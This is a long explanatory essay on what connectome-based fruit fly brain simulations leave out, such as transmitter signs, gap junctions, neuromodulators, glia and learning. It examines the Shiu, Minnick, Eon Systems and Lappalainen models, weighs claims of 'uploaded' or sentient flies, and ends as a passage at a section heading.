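# What connectome-only brain models leave out

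## What a wiring diagram records and what a running model needs

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or points of contact, between them. Researchers usually make one by slicing a brain and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. The first, in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a worm. The largest to date by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. Specialists learned of it in October 2025, when HHMI Janelia, the research campus in Virginia that led the work, announced it in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026), by Berg, Beckett and colleagues, appeared in a journal on September 3, 2026, and brought the map to a wider public. Within days, programmers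 were running simulations built from it inside video games.

Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, was among the first to use the map. Within two days of its publication, with no help except OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, he had a simulated fly flying around a glass chamber in the building game Minecraft, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). By the following Monday, others were training the map to play the shooting game Doom and Super Mario 64, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In the Doom version, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the resulting activity works the controls, and damage to the player triggers a reinforcing signal in two dopamine cells, according to Alex Wormuth, an engineer at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, quoted by the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus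 in *A Google lemodellezte egy gyümölcslégy agyát, és tudjátok, mit csinál most?*.

One commenter on Smith's demonstration felt sorry for a simulated fly that could smell nothing, and a Reddit user suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault flatly denies this in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), saying that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. The blogger Matt Webb, in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026), thought the simulated fly unlikely to be sentient but still had "a nagging feeling of wrongness" about it all.

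Most of the demonstrations do less than their videos suggest. Mineault mostly found no full loop from sensation to movement in those whose source code he could locate. The model that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had overtrained on a single song and made little use of its visual input. Other programmers had trained a flexible control program on top of the connectome, but such a program can learn a game even without the connectome. Downes (2026), in *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn*, relays a builder's account of a model that played Pong and never improved. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a more faithful attempt, a simulation of all 166,700 neurons with a webcam for eyes. Its 815 motor neurons drive the legs of a small walking machine, and the machine's motion sensors feed back into the simulated sense of balance. Even this simulation uses a standard formula for each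 cell's behavior, though its wiring comes from a fly.

A connectome-only model takes its structure from a connectome, and its builder assumes the other settings instead of measuring them in the animal the connectome came from. It falls well short of an emulation, which would reproduce a brain's causal workings closely enough to behave as the original would in any situation.

Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, though Webb uses the word more loosely, for the capacity to feel and experience at all. Affect means the states themselves, such as pain, fear or pleasure. Biologists have looked for signs of affect in flies and worms, and have found some behavior that is at least suggestive. Even if that evidence is good, it comes from whole living animals, in which the wiring operates along with chemistry and many cells that the wiring diagram leaves out. If the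 wiring alone produces the behavior that counts as a sign of fear, the evidence also gives some support for affect in a good simulation of the wiring. That support is much weaker if the behavior depends on a part that the simulation lacks.

### From a brain to a matrix

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other cells raise or lower it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a thin fiber called the axon to the cell's chemical synapses. There the spike triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and binds to receptors on the next neuron. The receptors let current flow, which shifts that neuron's voltage slightly towards the threshold (excitation) or away from it (inhibition).

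Electron microscopes can resolve the places where this happens. Technicians first stain the brain with heavy metals so that the membranes stand out. For the male fly, the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes seven microscopes running over 13 months. Each used a focused ion beam to shave away extremely thin layers of tissue while an electron beam imaged the exposed face. The resulting image covers 0.082 cubic millimeters of tissue and contains 160 trillion three-dimensional pixels, each eight nanometers on a side.

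Software then has to work out which pixels belong to which cell. Google Research contributed a neural network that starts from one pixel and spreads outward to every other pixel of the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). It sometimes joins two cells or breaks one in half, and people have to correct these mistakes. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) puts the human labor at the equivalent of 44 years. Unlike earlier fly maps, the resulting map includes a brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck, so a researcher can follow a path from the eye to the leg in one animal.

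A second program finds the synapses. In the male fly it detected 46 million releasing sites facing 312 million receiving sites (a fly synapse typically has one sender and several receivers). Berg and colleagues estimate that about 82% of its detections are real and that it catches about 81% of the synapses that exist. When a connectome is called "complete", the word refers to its neurons. Berg and colleagues are confident that they have essentially every neuron they could trace, but only 40.1% of the detected connections have both ends on a proofread neuron. That comes to about 125 million connections, the figure Januszewski and Jain give. Most of the rest end on loose fragments that nobody has yet attached to a cell.

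The connectome a modeler downloads is essentially a matrix of synapse counts. Each neuron has a number, and the entry $A_{ij}$, in row $i$ and column $j$, is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. If neuron 7 makes twelve synapses onto neuron 3, then $A_{3,7} = 12$. Synapses from neuron 3 to neuron 7 are counted in a separate entry, $A_{7,3}$, which may well be zero. Row 3 therefore shows all the inputs to neuron 3, and column 7 shows all the outputs of neuron 7. Berg and colleagues count 25.6 million connections among 166,391 neurons in the male fly, so fewer than one in a thousand entries in its matrix is nonzero. Each connection has about five synapses on average.

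### What the builder has to supply

The matrix alone is not enough to run a simulation. The table below lists what the adult fly maps contain and what a modeler must find elsewhere or guess.

| Feature | What the map records | What a simulation must add |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Nearly every cell, its shape and its type | Threshold, time constants, ion channels |
| Chemical synapses | Location, and number for each pair | Strength and delay |
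| Excitation or inhibition | A predicted neurotransmitter | The receptors on the receiving cell |
| Gap junctions | Very little (the worm map includes them) | Location and conductance |
| Neuromodulators | Some of the cells likely to release them | Spread, receptors and effects |
| Glia | No place in the neuron-to-neuron matrix | Their activity and its effect on neurons |
| Learning | A single moment | Rules for changing synapses |

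Synaptic weight is how strongly a signal at a synapse changes the receiving neuron, and synaptic sign is whether the synapse excites or inhibits it. A modeler needs the total effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$, which is roughly the number of synapses, times the strength of a typical one, times plus one for excitation or minus one for inhibition. The wiring diagram supplies the number of synapses. *A connectome is not enough*, a 2021 review by Scheffer and Meinertzhagen, counted the sign, strength and timing of connections as unknown, because electron microscopy showed neither the transmitter nor the receptors.

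Software can now predict a neuron's transmitter from the images, and FlyWire, the project that published a female fly's brain of 139,255 neurons in 2024, assigns a dominant transmitter to most cells. But a transmitter's effect also depends on the receptor it meets, and the matrix doesn't record receptors. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen give the example of T5, a cell in the fly's visual system that responds to motion in one direction. To do this, T5 needs different responses at the base and the tip of its input branch. Its main inputs all appear to use the same transmitter, acetylcholine, so the difference most likely lies in which receptors are at each end.

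A gap junction, or electrical synapse, is a channel that carries current directly between two cells, without a chemical in between. The worm's map includes gap junctions, but the adult fly maps largely omit them because the usual way of preparing fly tissue for the microscope shows them poorly. This omission matters because two neurons may have both a chemical and an electrical connection, and current can then take a route that is missing from the matrix. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* quotes the neuroscientist Eve Marder as saying that without the electrical connections, a modeler will miss many parallel pathways.

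Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons or synapses respond, often for seconds to hours. One family, the monoamines, includes dopamine, serotonin and octopamine. Neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids, form a much larger group. Both can diffuse away from the point of release and act on receptors outside any synapse with the releasing cell. This is called extrasynaptic signaling. For example, the fly peptide SIFamide has a role in sleep and sexual behavior. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen note that only four neurons are thought to make it, while receptors for it occur all over the brain. A matrix of synapses includes the connections of those four cells but does not show how widely their peptide can act. Modulators can also interact. With hundreds of known and potential modulators, there are tens of thousands of possible interactions, and the combined effect of two modulators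 may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Glia are the cells of the nervous system that are not neurons. They support and insulate neurons, which biologists long thought was their whole role. They also take up transmitters and modulators, and some sense neural activity and alter it. One layer of the fly's visual system has six structurally distinct types of glia, about half the number of neuron types they surround. Many chemical synapses run between neurons and glia, and Scheffer and Meinertzhagen say that their role is not well understood.

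A wiring diagram also omits a neuron's intrinsic dynamics, meaning how it behaves because of its own ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through its membrane), apart from its inputs. Some neurons fire in bursts or keep up a rhythm without input, and an image of the cell does not show which ones. Mineault points out that a mechanical simulation would need the density of dozens of kinds of channel along every branch, and nobody has those data for a whole fly. Most modelers instead use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simplified unit that sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold. In the simplest models, every neuron in the brain has the same settings.

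The last row of the table, learning, applies to those dopamine cells in Doom. A living fly learns, at least in its mushroom body (the insect's center for learning and memory), by changing the strength of existing synapses. The change seems to require dopamine to arrive while certain other neurons are active, and the dopamine acts over a radius of roughly two micrometers, beyond the nearest synapse. The map shows where the dopamine cells are and which cells they connect to, but not what dopamine does when it arrives. A programmer who wants damage in the game to teach the simulated fly anything must therefore write the rule for how dopamine changes synapses by hand.

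### A long-running dispute

The 1986 map of the worm's wiring gave neuroscientists an early test in their argument over how much wiring explains. Biologists killed individual neurons with a laser and found which ones the worm needs to back away from a touch on the head. The touch-sensing cells make 58 synapses, but only two of these, both gap junctions, form the key link to the neuron that the response depends on. A modeler who ranked the connections by number of synapses would have overlooked that link.

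In 2012 Sebastian Seung, now at Princeton, and J. Anthony Movshon of New York University debated the value of connectomes at Columbia University. According to The Transmitter, Seung argued that such a map could reveal the brain's computations and give insight into perception and memory. Movshon replied that one could know how every neuron connects to every other and still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behavior. A year later Marder and Cori Bargmann published a commentary in *Nature Methods* asking what modelers would need besides the connections, starting with which connections excite and which inhibit.

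Scheffer and Meinertzhagen listed at least 15 areas in which the fly needed more work after the connectome. They used an engineer's test of understanding, by which a person understands a system if they can predict, without doing the experiment, what will happen when some part of it is switched on or off. They rated current understanding of neuromodulators, glia and synaptic change as low, and of gap junctions as medium. Scheffer also helped make the male fly map, so the list comes partly from someone who builds connectomes.

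Seung's side has since had successes. Fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next, and in some places the function can be inferred from the wiring. Mineault mentions the fly's internal compass, a physical ring of neurons wired so that activity moves around it as the animal turns. Seung says the map has cut years from the search for the neurons behind a given behavior. But when Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford compared the predictions of connectome-based models with recordings from the fly's visual system, the two did not always match. Cell types that shared some of their connections did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin thinks the simulations show roughly what a region does but become unreliable at the level of the single cell. His assessment seems about right so far, though that may change as modelers add recorded activity and, eventually, the electrical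 synapses.

All of these people judge a model by whether it predicts which neurons respond and what the animal then does. That standard is sensible for neuroscience, but someone worried about suffering needs a somewhat different one. A simulation of the fly's taste circuits produced activity in neurons that help extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, towards sugar, and when experimenters silenced those neurons in living flies, the movement stopped. The simulation may have identified the right neurons without containing anything that corresponds to the fly's liking the sugar (if flies do like sugar), because the movement might need only a few fast synapses while the liking depends on chemistry that the model never had.

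## The whole-brain fly model that gives every synapse the same unit strength

The taste simulation was one use of a model of the entire fly brain, and most later fly simulations have copied that model or built on it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They made it from an early release of the FlyWire map with 127,400 neurons. Every neuron has the same settings and every synapse has the same strength, which is the only number the researchers tuned themselves. Mineault calls such minimal simulations "YOLO sims".

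### Following one spike

Each neuron $i$ has a voltage $v_i$ and a second quantity, $g_i$, that keeps track of recent input. Between spikes the two change like this:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{\tau_m}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau_s}$$

The first equation pulls the voltage towards $V_{\text{rest}} + g_i$. Without input, $g_i$ is zero and the voltage leaks back to rest. The second equation makes the effect of any input fade. If the voltage passes the threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage and $g_i$ return to their starting values, and for a moment it cannot respond to anything. Shortly after neuron $j$ fires, each neuron it connects to receives a jump in $g$:

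$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + w_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = s_j \times A_{ij} \times 0.275 \text{ mV}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the synapse count from the connectome's matrix, and $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ is excitatory and $-1$ if it is inhibitory.

| Setting, the same for all neurons | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage $V_{\text{rest}}$, also the voltage after a spike | −52 mV |
| Threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant $\tau_m$ | 20 ms |
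| Decay time of synaptic input $\tau_s$ | 5 ms |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| Delay from a spike to its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Strength of one synapse | 0.275 mV |

All of these values except the last come from earlier fly models and recordings. Shiu and colleagues chose the last, 0.275 mV, based on the response of MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis. At that strength, sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second bring MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum rate. The model uses the same value for every synapse, including those involved in vision and memory, even though it was chosen from one motor neuron's response to sugar.

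Suppose neuron A makes 20 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest, and A fires once. For 1.8 milliseconds nothing happens. Then $g$ in neuron B jumps from zero to $20 \times 0.275 = 5.5$ mV. B's voltage starts to climb from −52 mV towards −46.5 mV, but it never gets near that level, because $g$ is already fading. Solving the two equations gives B's height above rest, $t$ milliseconds after the jump:

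$$v - V_{\text{rest}} = \frac{5.5}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right) \text{ mV}$$

B's voltage rises by 0.87 mV, peaking after about 9 milliseconds, and then returns to rest. To fire, B has to rise by 7 mV. Eight neurons like A firing at the same instant would raise it by 6.93 mV, so it would take nine to make B fire. One spike from one neuron is enough only if the connection has about 160 synapses, and the average connection in the male fly has about five. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 160-synapse figure for its model, which uses these equations and values.

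If A is inhibitory, B's voltage drops by 0.87 mV instead. In this model, the drop often has no effect on B's firing, because every neuron is silent until stimulated and a silent neuron can't fire any less. In a living brain, many neurons fire all the time.

### From an image to a plus or minus sign

The sign is harder to obtain than the count. Experts can tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones by eye in larger animals, but nobody can do this reliably in insects. Laboratory methods can take weeks for each cell type, and biologists know the transmitter for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the fly's central brain. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to predict the rest. They used neurons whose transmitter other laboratories had already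 established, and cut out an image cube, 640 nanometers on a side, around each releasing site. They trained the network to classify these cubes as acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, dopamine, serotonin or octopamine.

On neurons that were not in its training data, the network predicted the neurotransmitter correctly for 87% of individual synapses. Taking a majority vote over each neuron's synapses gave the correct answer for 94% of neurons. For the FlyWire brain, the predictions agreed with published evidence for 91% of the cell types the team could check. However, the network identified only 33% of the known serotonin cell types, probably because its training data for this brain included just five serotonin neurons. It also labeled the Kenyon cells, the mushroom-body neurons that encode odors, as dopamine neurons, although they release acetylcholine.

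Shiu and colleagues turned these predictions into signs with a simple rule. If more than half of a neuron's releasing sites come out as GABA or glutamate, all of its synapses are inhibitory. Otherwise they are all excitatory. By the network's predictions, about 55% of the neurons use acetylcholine, 24% glutamate, 14% GABA, and the remaining 7% dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. (The mistake about Kenyon cells happens to do no harm here, since the rule gives dopamine and acetylcholine the same sign.)

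The rule can fail even when the transmitter is right, because receptors differ. Acetylcholine generally excites and GABA inhibits, but glutamate can do either. It inhibits a fly neuron through the GluClα channel and excites it through several other receptors. Eckstein and colleagues calculated from gene-expression data that about 80% of central-brain neurons make RNA for both kinds. One glutamate neuron may therefore excite one of its partners and inhibit another, and they suspect that this happens in a circuit that steers the fly away from an unpleasant smell. When Shiu and colleagues made all glutamate excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, so inhibition is the better guess overall, but the model applies that one guess to a quarter of the brain.

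The network sometimes gets an important neuron's transmitter wrong. The APL neuron releases GABA, which keeps most Kenyon cells quiet so that each odor activates only a few. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, APL's predicted transmitter is acetylcholine, so APL excites Kenyon cells in their model instead of inhibiting them.

Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model represents neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine less well than the others. They counted all three chemicals as excitatory, as did Minnick and colleagues. A dopamine neuron with 20 synapses onto neuron B therefore has exactly the same effect as neuron A did. It raises B's voltage by at most 0.87 mV, and most of that effect is gone 50 milliseconds later. The model leaves out the slower and wider effects these chemicals have as neuromodulators.

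### Predictions about feeding and grooming

Still, the model predicts much about living flies. When Shiu and colleagues drove the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the response depends on the fly's particular wiring. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten respond to sugar in the model, and eight of them activate MN9. Flies need five of the ten for the behavior, and silencing three of those five in the model clearly weakens the response.

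The largest test used optogenetics, in which a light-sensitive channel lets experimenters activate chosen neurons with a laser. The team activated 106 cell types from the feeding region one at a time and checked whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them moved the proboscis. The model was therefore right for 95% of the cell types, but because most of them didn't move the proboscis, predicting no movement every time would have scored 87%. Over all 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% if the optogenetic screen is excluded.

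Some of the correct predictions were surprising, which makes them better evidence. Researchers had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons, which respond to low salt, made it attractive to flies. In the model, these neurons suppress MN9. When the team activated them in living flies, as the model had predicted, the flies extended the proboscis less often towards weak sugar but still did so towards strong sugar. Bitter-sensing neurons suppressed the response to both.

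The grooming circuit, which a fly uses to wipe dust off its antennae with its front legs, is an even better example. When the team stimulated 147 touch-sensitive neurons from the antenna in the model, the activity reached all four cell types that earlier work had tied to this behavior. The first of the four, aBN1, receives 103 synapses from one group of touch neurons and 78 from another, so a reader of the matrix would expect both groups to activate it. In the model only the first group did so strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same. A possible explanation from the simulation is that the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, but the team did not test this in flies.

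Two of the failures result from things the model lacks. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not a simulated one. Phantom inhibits a second cell type, which inhibits a third, which drives MN9. Phantom probably works in the fly by stopping the second type from inhibiting the third, but the second type is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it has no effect.

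The other failure is a cell type called Usnea. Activating or silencing it strongly affects feeding in flies, but the model predicted neither effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through a neuropeptide, so they suppressed, only in Usnea, a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides. This impaired feeding in the same way as silencing the neuron. Usnea therefore seems to depend on neuropeptide signaling, which the model leaves out, even though it belongs to the circuit where the model does best.

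More than 99% of the simulated brain stays silent in these experiments. Weak sugar input makes 45 of the 127,400 neurons fire, and the strongest makes 455 fire. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) used the sugar experiment to check a version of the model on special-purpose chips, partly because activity in a few hundred neurons is easy to compare. The experiments are less useful for the question of feeling, because they validate a few short routes from sense organ to muscle, and such routes could work just as well with the rest of the brain switched off.

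### An untrained brain and nerve cord

The FlyWire map ends at the neck. Minnick and colleagues instead used a connectome that covers both the brain and the nerve cord of one female fly. They kept every value in the table above, including the 0.275 mV. Their network has 172,433 units, 6,281 of which are glia. The glia appeared in the list of connections, and the researchers treated them as neurons, though these cells almost never fire.

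The researchers chose 15 pathways with a known role in behavior and wrote down their criteria for success in advance. Seven passed, including the feeding response to sugar and its suppression by bitter taste, the route from the eye's looming detectors to the neuron that triggers an escape jump, and a command for front-leg grooming. Each effect also had to disappear when the researchers shuffled the wiring. Signals reached the target neuron at some level of stimulation in pathways that supplied at least 2% of its input, but not in those that supplied 0.03% or less.

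The tuned strength did not work well on the new map. In the FlyWire model, 100 spikes a second from the sugar neurons bring MN9 close to its maximum. In the model built on the new map, the same input leaves MN9 silent, and doubling it produces only about two spikes a second. This may be partly because the two projects detect synapses differently, since the newer map has only about a fifth as many output synapses per Kenyon cell as an earlier map.

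The model sometimes passed a test but still got the behavior wrong. A steering neuron called DNa02 turns a walking fly towards the side the neuron is on by lowering the activity of the legs there, which shortens their strides. The simulated network has no background activity to lower, so DNa02 instead raises the drive to those legs and the simulated body turns the wrong way. Adding some background activity partly corrects this.

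Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body, and tested whether it could find odor sources behind walls. It reached 95% of the 32 sources in nine arenas. A shuffled network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections and its signs but had random partners, reached 18%. Since nobody had trained any part of the network or its links to the body, this difference is good evidence that the fly's wiring contributes something to the search.

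The network contributes less than the score suggests. A ready-made controller moves the legs, and a hand-written rule turns the body by comparing the odor on the left with the odor on the right. The network gives that rule a single number, the balance between mushroom-body output neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. With the mushroom body removed, the simulated fly stopped reaching odor sources in a test arena. When the researchers fixed the number at 1.44, it reached all of them again, still without a mushroom body. They call the number valence, a word psychologists also use for how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, but in the simulation it is the difference between two spike counts, divided by a constant.

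The model's internal response to odors is very different from a fly's. An odor activates 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells in a living fly but 68% in the model, where most of the activated cells keep firing after the odor is gone. The main cause is a class of neurons near the start of the odor pathway. In the fly, they excite other cells largely through electrical synapses, which the connectome lacks. The model instead gives full strength to all their chemical synapses, which creates a self-sustaining loop.

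The flaw shows up when the simulated fly has to learn. The researchers added a rule by which a punishment signal weakens the output synapses of recently active Kenyon cells. After training with an odor and punishment together, none of 20 simulated flies went to the odor. But none went to it after punishment without any odor either, because their Kenyon cells had been firing all along. After the researchers cut the synapses in the faulty loop to 15% of their strength, the fly avoided the odor only if it had smelled it during punishment.

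Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, encountered the same loop in the FlyWire model. Nearly all odors produced the same response until Asis reversed the sign of 44 neurons and multiplied another set of weights by eight. The model then learned to respond less to a punished odor. Its response in the neurons that promote approach fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second, while its response to other odors changed little. But the model has no sensors for pain or shock, so Asis delivered the punishment by making 12 dopamine neurons fire at random. Asis could not test reward learning because sugar did not activate the reward-related dopamine neurons in this version. In both studies, "punishment" is a signal from the programmer that weakens certain synapses. This could be a fairly accurate copy of how a fly's synapses change when it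 learns from something painful, but neither simulation contains the painful event.

### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats, beside a flickering picture of its brain. A few days later the company's chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to Preserving Hope's blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*.

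Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is mainly the Shiu model (Philip Shiu helped build the demonstration), and the body is NeuroMechFly. The program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Virtual sugar on a leg or the proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then runs for one step, and the program reads the firing of a few output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 sets forward speed, a pair of grooming neurons starts cleaning, and MN9 starts feeding. Controllers in the body turn these signals into joint movements, which change what the fly senses next.

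The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. When the virtual fly crosses the sand, the brain model provides something like a speed and a direction, and the controller coordinates the six legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon's simulation includes none of them. Preserving Hope argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. That seems right about the video, but it slightly underrates the brain model, whose feeding and grooming circuits had passed tests in real flies.

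Researchers at the University of Washington made a similar point in *The digital sphinx*. When they connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between the two, the fly walked. The preprint came out two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. One reviewer wanted to see a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's, and another noted that the worm's circuits also produce rhythms, which might have helped. Still, when a trained network translates between the brain and the legs, lifelike walking is very weak evidence about the brain. Minnick and colleagues' comparison with shuffled wiring is more informative, even though their simulated fly looked less impressive.

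Eon itself lists many of the limits. It calls the visual activity on screen "somewhat decorative" because that activity has little influence on behavior. The team chose by hand how strongly an event in the virtual world drives a sensory neuron and how far the firing of an output neuron turns the body. The team reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that descend from a fly's brain to its nerve cord. Steps of 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviors, and the model neurons have neither the shapes nor the variety of ion channels of real ones. Eon also says the result does not prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

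Eon says that learning, hormonal changes and internal state are also largely missing. A living fly's response to sugar depends on its hunger, arousal and recent experience, and neuromodulators do much of that adjusting. In the brain model Eon used, a recently fed fly and a starving fly respond to sugar in the same way.

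## One fly wiring diagram with many possible cell settings

The Shiu model gives every neuron the same settings, and its builders tuned only one number. Real neurons differ, and even a small difference can change what a circuit does. Take a neuron that excites itself through a loop, so that each unit of its activity returns $w$ units of input. If an input to the neuron alone would fade with time constant $\tau$, the loop stretches this to

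$$\tau_{\text{loop}} = \frac{\tau}{1 - w}$$

With $\tau = 20$ ms and $w = 0.5$, activity fades with a time constant of 40 ms. With $w = 0.99$, the time constant is two seconds, long enough to serve as a short memory. With $w$ above 1, activity grows until something else stops it. A connectome shows the loop and its number of synapses but not the value of $w$, so the same map fits all three cases.

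A modeler can rule out many of these possibilities by requiring the simulated circuit to behave like the real one. How many remain depends on the circuit.

### Fifty models of one motion circuit

The strongest case for wiring diagrams comes from the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Early maps of a small piece of it showed that T4 and T5, cells that each respond to motion in one direction, receive different inputs at different places along their branches. According to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, this started a decade of experiments on how these cells work.

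Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, simulated this circuit with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that the same wiring repeats in each of 721 columns across the eye. This is an idealization, since cells of one type vary in their partners and in their numbers of synapses, as Wernet and Silies (2026) point out in *Imprecision in Vision*. Many of these neurons don't spike, so each has only a voltage, which changes like this:

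$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j w_{ij}\, f(V_j) + e_i, \qquad w_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \times \sigma_{ij} \times N_{ij}$$

$f(V_j)$ is the output of neuron $j$, which is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, and $e_i$ is the light falling on a photoreceptor. The synapse count $N_{ij}$ comes from the connectome. The sign $\sigma_{ij}$ comes mostly from data on which genes each cell type expresses, including receptor genes in a few cases. The photoreceptor R8 releases both acetylcholine and histamine, so its sign in the model depends on whether the receiving cell has the histamine receptor.

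Training must find the remaining quantities, which are the strength of a single synapse ($\alpha_{ij}$), the time constant and the resting voltage. Cells of the same type share these settings, so ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are twice as strong as five, but five synapses from another type of cell may be stronger or weaker. This leaves 734 unknown numbers, made up of 604 synapse strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages (one large cell counts twice). Without the connectome there would be about three million, even with settings shared within each type.

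To find them, Lappalainen and colleagues showed the simulated eye clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion at every point in the picture is known. A second, small network, the decoder, estimated the motion from the circuit's activity. The decoder received only one instant at a time, so the circuit had to detect the motion. After each batch of clips, the training program calculated how a small change in each setting would affect the error and adjusted all the settings slightly to reduce it. The team repeated this procedure to produce 50 models with the same wiring but different settings.

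The team built the models without using recordings from flies, so it could test them against such recordings. It compared the models' responses with results from 26 earlier studies, focusing on the ten models that did the task best (not all 50, as The Transmitter reported). Experiments had established whether 32 cell types prefer light to get brighter or darker. The median across the models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly made T4 sensitive to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones, while the cells that feed them showed no preference for direction. One of the clear errors was in Tm4, an input to T5, which responded to flashes of light with the wrong sign.

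The team then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Models with the full wiring and random settings still predicted brightness preferences accurately but did poorly on direction. Trained models given only which types of cell connect, and not which individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly. Models could predict that a cell responds to direction without the synapse counts, but they needed the counts to predict which direction.

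In another test, all 37 excitatory types had to share one group of settings and all 22 inhibitory types another, and the predictions became about as poor as with random settings. Detecting motion requires some inputs to arrive later than others, which is hard to arrange if most cells have the same time constant. Identical settings work well enough for the route from sugar to the proboscis in the Shiu model, probably because that route doesn't depend on such timing differences.

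### Upward or downward

T4c is the kind of T4 cell that responds to upward motion in a living fly. Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 models fell into three groups based on how this cell behaved. T4c preferred upward motion in the first group, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. Liu (2026) calculated in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that a model reporting no motion at all would score 5.77. The models whose T4c preferred downward motion therefore achieved about 96% of the improvement over that score that the models with the correct preference did.

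Both solutions use the same synapses. T4c receives excitation from the middle of its patch of the visual field and inhibition from Mi4 cells on the upper side and Mi9 cells on the lower side. In the correct models, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark. A bright edge moving down reaches Mi4 first, and the slow inhibition from Mi4 arrives in time to cancel the excitation from the middle. A bright edge moving up excites the middle first, and the inhibition comes too late to stop T4c from responding. In the other group, Mi4 and Mi9 have swapped preferences, so a bright edge triggers inhibition from below and T4c responds to downward motion instead.

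The task hardly distinguishes between these solutions, probably because the decoder trains together with the circuit. It can learn that activity in T4c means "down" as easily as "up". The team also flipped and rotated the film clips at random during training, which would remove most of the difference between upward and downward motion. In a fly, T4c sends its output to other neurons with their own wiring, and a reversed signal would presumably make the animal steer wrongly. A model that included more of the brain and the body might therefore rule out the backwards solution.

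A simpler remedy is to measure the direction preference of T4c in one living fly. An experimenter can then discard all the models in the wrong groups, and the remaining models also get Mi4 and Mi9 right. Task error helps somewhat too, since models that did the task better generally had more realistic direction tuning (a correlation of 0.60). But a difference of 0.019 in task error is weak evidence of what a cell does.

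These models have the fly's wiring and perform the task correctly, but in some of them identified cells do the opposite of what they do in the fly. This matters for any argument that uses a simulation's behavior to infer what is happening inside it.

### A fair comparison with shuffled wiring

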